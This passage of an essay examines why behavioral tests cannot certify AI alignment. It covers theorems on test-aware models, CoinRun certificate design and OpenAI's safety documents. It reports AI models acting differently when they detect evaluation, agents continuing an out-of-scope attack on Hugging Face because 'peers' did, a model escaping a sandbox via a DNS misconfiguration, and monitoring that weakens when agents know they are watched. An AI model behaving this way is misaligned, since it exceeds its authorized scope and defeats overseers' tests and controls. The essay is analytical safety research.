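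Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about such models. He uses "hypothesis" to mean a full account of how an agent behaves in every possible interaction. Under hypothesis $\theta$, the agent takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid h,z)$, where $h$ is the interaction so far and $z$ is any cue that carries information about whether this is a test. He makes three assumptions:

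- The evaluator observes the agent in only a finite set of interactions.
- The possible hypotheses include some on which the agent's behavior depends on the cue.
- Two different hypotheses, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, agree on all the interactions in the test and differ on some outside it.

It follows that no rule for interpreting the test results can distinguish $\theta$ from $\theta'$. The probability of any record of the test depends on the evaluator's moves, the cue and the agent's responses. All of these are the same under both hypotheses, so for every possible set of results $D$,

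$$P_\theta(D)=P_{\theta'}(D).$$

The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption. If two hypotheses agree on everything the evaluator could see, she obviously can't tell them apart, even if the agent recognizes nothing. This is already true of a coin-seeker and a wall-seeker on levels with the coin at the end.

If an agent can't recognize tests, the reviewer can move a coin to tell whether it seeks coins or walls, and it will do in use what it did in the test. If a model can tell when it is being tested, she can add any situation she likes and still learn only how the model behaves in that situation when it detects a test. Inputs with no sign of a test make up 0% of her test and perhaps nearly all of real use, so the earlier bound would not limit failures in use, even after three million clean runs.

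Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a bridge over lava. Visible guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but are there only half the time in use. One agent avoids the lava either way, and another takes a dangerous shortcut when there are few guardrails. Over 100,000 episodes in each setting, the two agents failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time in the test, and 0.024% and 48.4% of the time in use. The second agent can behave like this without any concept of a test, just by responding to something that the test layouts happen to have in common.

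He also trained a small open-weight language model to give one harmless response when its instructions announced an evaluation and a different harmless response when they did not. The model did this consistently on new prompts, but it mostly stopped switching when he reworded the announcements. This shows that a current model can have a policy that depends on test cues, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such a policy, because he trained the model to have one.

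The paper includes a more encouraging result as well. If tests and real use are equally likely beforehand, the difference between an agent's behavior in the two is limited by how much its observations reveal about which one it is in:

$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}.$$

$V$ is the largest difference in the probability of any outcome between the test and real use, and $I(Z;R)$ is the information, in nats, that the agent's observations $Z$ carry about the setting $R$. If they carry 0.005 nats, the chance of a bad action can differ by at most ten percentage points between tests and real use. If they fully reveal the setting, they carry about 0.69 nats, and the limit is above 100%, so it provides no constraint. A moved coin also reveals the setting if it never appears in tests, so keeping $I(Z;R)$ small requires tests that resemble real use in every respect, including the mixture of inputs.

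Santos-Grueiro regards passing a behavioral test as necessary but insufficient evidence of alignment, though he doesn't claim that good behavior is a sign of deception. He suggests that evidence from a model's internal states could separate hypotheses that its behavior cannot.

### Proving good behavior on every input

A mathematical proof that the agent behaves well on every possible input would cover the inputs that tests leave out. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no general procedure for providing such proofs can be sound, complete and tractable for all AI systems. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable one has a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the system.

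One of Agarwal's two theorems shows that checking certain properties of ordinary feedforward neural networks is NP-complete. On the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, any fully general method will therefore take impractically long on some networks. The theorem also shows that the problem is undecidable for systems that can run any program, so no procedure always reaches a correct answer. Agarwal notes that language models with a fixed context window and finite precision fall under the NP-completeness result, not the undecidability result.

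The other theorem concerns evidence. A tractable procedure can try only finitely many inputs, and some aligned system and some misaligned one will respond identically to all of them. A sound procedure must reject both, so it isn't complete. In Agarwal's example, a classifier takes numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 for those above its threshold $\theta$. It counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 respond identically to every input below 0.04 or above 0.06, so a tester who tries only those inputs can't tell which is aligned.

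Agarwal's definition gives the procedure the system itself, but the theorem's proof covers only procedures that observe how the system responds to inputs they choose. Anyone who can read the classifier's stored threshold can compare it with 0.05. Even a tester who can't read it could try the input 0.05, which gives the right answer for every classifier except one whose threshold is exactly 0.05. A smaller gap is that Agarwal assumes only that the two matching systems have different alignment scores, while the proof needs those scores to be on opposite sides of the pass mark.

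With these points repaired, the second theorem holds for testers who can only observe behavior, and it comes close to Santos-Grueiro's result. The claim that no procedure can have all three properties holds regardless, because the hardness of checking neural networks is enough to establish it (assuming P ≠ NP). But Agarwal also claims that a second, independent barrier would remain for every procedure even if P equaled NP, and that claim does not hold.

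These are worst-case results about procedures that must work for every system, which is the more important limitation for a reviewer with one agent to certify. Großmann, who cites Agarwal, accepts that the results don't show that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. A reviewer can also give up completeness by using a procedure that sometimes declines to issue a certificate. Agarwal shows that a procedure can have any two of the three properties, and gives the example of existing tools that soundly certify a network's behavior over a limited set of inputs in polynomial time.

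*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) replies that limiting the inputs doesn't help, because the same conflict between the three properties arises on bounded domains. But its argument again requires a procedure that decides the hardest cases correctly, and a reviewer who can withhold a certificate doesn't need such a procedure. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that the difficulty remains even if we tolerate a small rate of error. Even if this is true of proofs, it doesn't affect the statistical bound. Showing that the failure rate was below 0.1% on a named distribution took 3,000 runs, and would take the same number for a network of any size, because the reviewer accepts a 5% risk of being misled and makes no claim about other inputs.

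Großmann's best reply is that even a low failure rate can produce many failures at scale. A system that fails on 0.1% of a million uses fails a thousand times, and showing that it fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million runs without a failure. A thousand missed coins hardly matter for a game-playing agent, but when a single failure could do serious damage, even a correct bounded certificate may not justify using the system.

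### What a defensible certificate includes

Other industries have long used safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes these as structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, and counts both releasing it to certain users and applying it to certain real-world tasks as deployment. Such a claim of safety is relative to a domain. It also concerns risk, not alignment, since a system with the wrong goal might be acceptably safe if it is contained well enough.

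A certificate for the CoinRun agent could use the same form:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Reaching the coin |
| Operating domain | Levels from a named version of the level generator, with standard contrast and the coin against the end wall |
| Tolerated failure rate | 0.1% of levels |
| Evidence | 3,000 independent levels without a failure, for these exact weights, with the results of any other agents tested |
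| Signs of leaving the domain | A coin away from the end wall, a change in the picture, or five failures in 1,000 runs |
| What ends its validity | Any further training, a new level generator, or a change in what the designers want |

Five failures in 1,000 runs is a reasonable alarm because an agent with a failure rate of 0.1% would fail five or more times only about 0.4% of the time. Naming the exact weights and the target deals with cases that a test of a frozen agent doesn't cover, such as the tree-cutting agent that never stops learning or the game studio that changes where it hides its coins.

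The operating domain is the hardest entry to write, because the reviewer has to decide which features of the situation matter. If a system works alongside others, their behavior is one of those features. Großmann mentions an investigation by the evaluation organization METR into a 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent recognized that the attack was outside its intended scope but continued, explaining that the task was impossible and citing "peers doing it". A developer could have tested that agent alone thousands of times without learning what it would do when other agents were taking part in an attack.

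### Asking for help on unfamiliar levels

Designers could have the agent ask for help whenever something looks unfamiliar, rather than rely on people to notice that the levels have changed. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the end and an expert agent on levels with the coin in varied places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 of the varied levels and let the expert choose its move whenever it asked for help.

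In one set of methods, the agent asked for help when its probabilities for the next move showed that it was uncertain. It always did better with these methods than when it never asked, even if it asked very rarely. But it mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of a level. The request therefore usually came too late to serve as a warning that the agent had left its operating domain.

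Trinh and colleagues then ran a program that detects unusual inputs on either the picture or the network's internal representation of it. Using the internal representation worked better than using the agent's uncertainty. But asking the expert at random moments did about as well, probably because it gave the expert a chance to steer the agent before it passed the coin.

To find out what information was missing, the researchers trained two more programs on the varied levels to decide when to call the expert. The one that received the picture called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's internal representation. It called the expert less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), apparently because it had learned to call near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the first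 agent's internal state does not seem to represent the coin.

This somewhat supports the view that such an agent was never pursuing the coin, though the evidence comes from one layer of the network and from changed levels. It matters more directly for certificates. Training had given the agent no reason to track the coin's position, so the agent couldn't notice that the position had changed. An alarm that relies on the agent to notice such a change can therefore fail for the same reason the agent does. A simple program that reads the coin's position from the level file would be more reliable, but somebody has to know in advance that the coin's position matters.

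An agent that asks for help depends on an expert who is available and knows what to do, so the reviewer is certifying the pair rather than the agent alone. Because the pair may have a low failure rate even when the expert often has to step in, the certificate should also include how often the agent asks for help.

### Alignment claims in OpenAI's safety documents

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It wanted to use smaller runs and evaluations to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding," according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The phrase implies that evidence of alignment can accumulate, but smaller runs are evidence about a larger one only if the same tendencies appear at both sizes.

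On September 29, OpenAI published proposals for safer reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI also recommended that developers track whether models recognize that they are being tested and set thresholds that block further progress. These measures address the problem in Santos-Grueiro's theorem only to the extent that developers can detect that recognition.

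The proposals cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* instead apply to covered models deployed externally, and in some cases to internal use where the risk comes from getting around oversight. Readers who want to know what OpenAI has assessed therefore have to check which stage each document covers. They need similar care with system cards, the reports that laboratories publish about their tests of new models. A low rate of bad behavior in test conversations is evidence about conversations of that kind, and it is weaker evidence if the model could tell that they were tests.

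OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, the company relies heavily on isolating models because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm." As models gain access to more systems, alignment and controls on the wider system become more important.

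This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it relies most on alignment just after a distribution shift. OpenAI intends to train frontier models with no live internet access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November document, employees may then give a model access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Good behavior in isolation gives no statistical bound for situations that can arise only with that access. The company evaluates models again at each stage, but the review before each move has to rely partly on evidence from narrower conditions.

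A model can also leave its operating domain without anyone deciding to change the conditions. IT之家 reports that on September 20 a research model in training used a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, to get limited internet access from an environment meant to have none. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Any certificate that covered the model only without internet access would have stopped applying once it gained that access.

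Stopping an agent quickly therefore helps make a limited certificate useful. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern being identified. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, it expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. IT之家 describes a separate control that can stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. These deadlines help only if monitoring detects the problem. Großmann doubts that it can do so reliably, and cites a finding by Kale and colleagues that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know they are being observed.

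OpenAI also confirmed in the November document that it was holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters had reported in September (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. A failed test can justify a firmer conclusion than a passed one, because a few clear failures show that a model is disposed to fail under some of the tested conditions, while thousands of successes show only that it rarely fails under them.

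OpenAI didn't need to settle whether the model was misaligned in general or only relative to its tests, because either was a reason not to release it. The difference would matter if the company later proposed releasing the same weights for a narrow set of tasks on which the model had always stayed within its scope. Someone who accepts the distribution-indexed verdict could approve this after enough clean runs, with a monitor to detect other tasks. Someone who accepts the retrospective verdict could also approve it, but would want the certificate to describe the model as misaligned but safe enough for those tasks.
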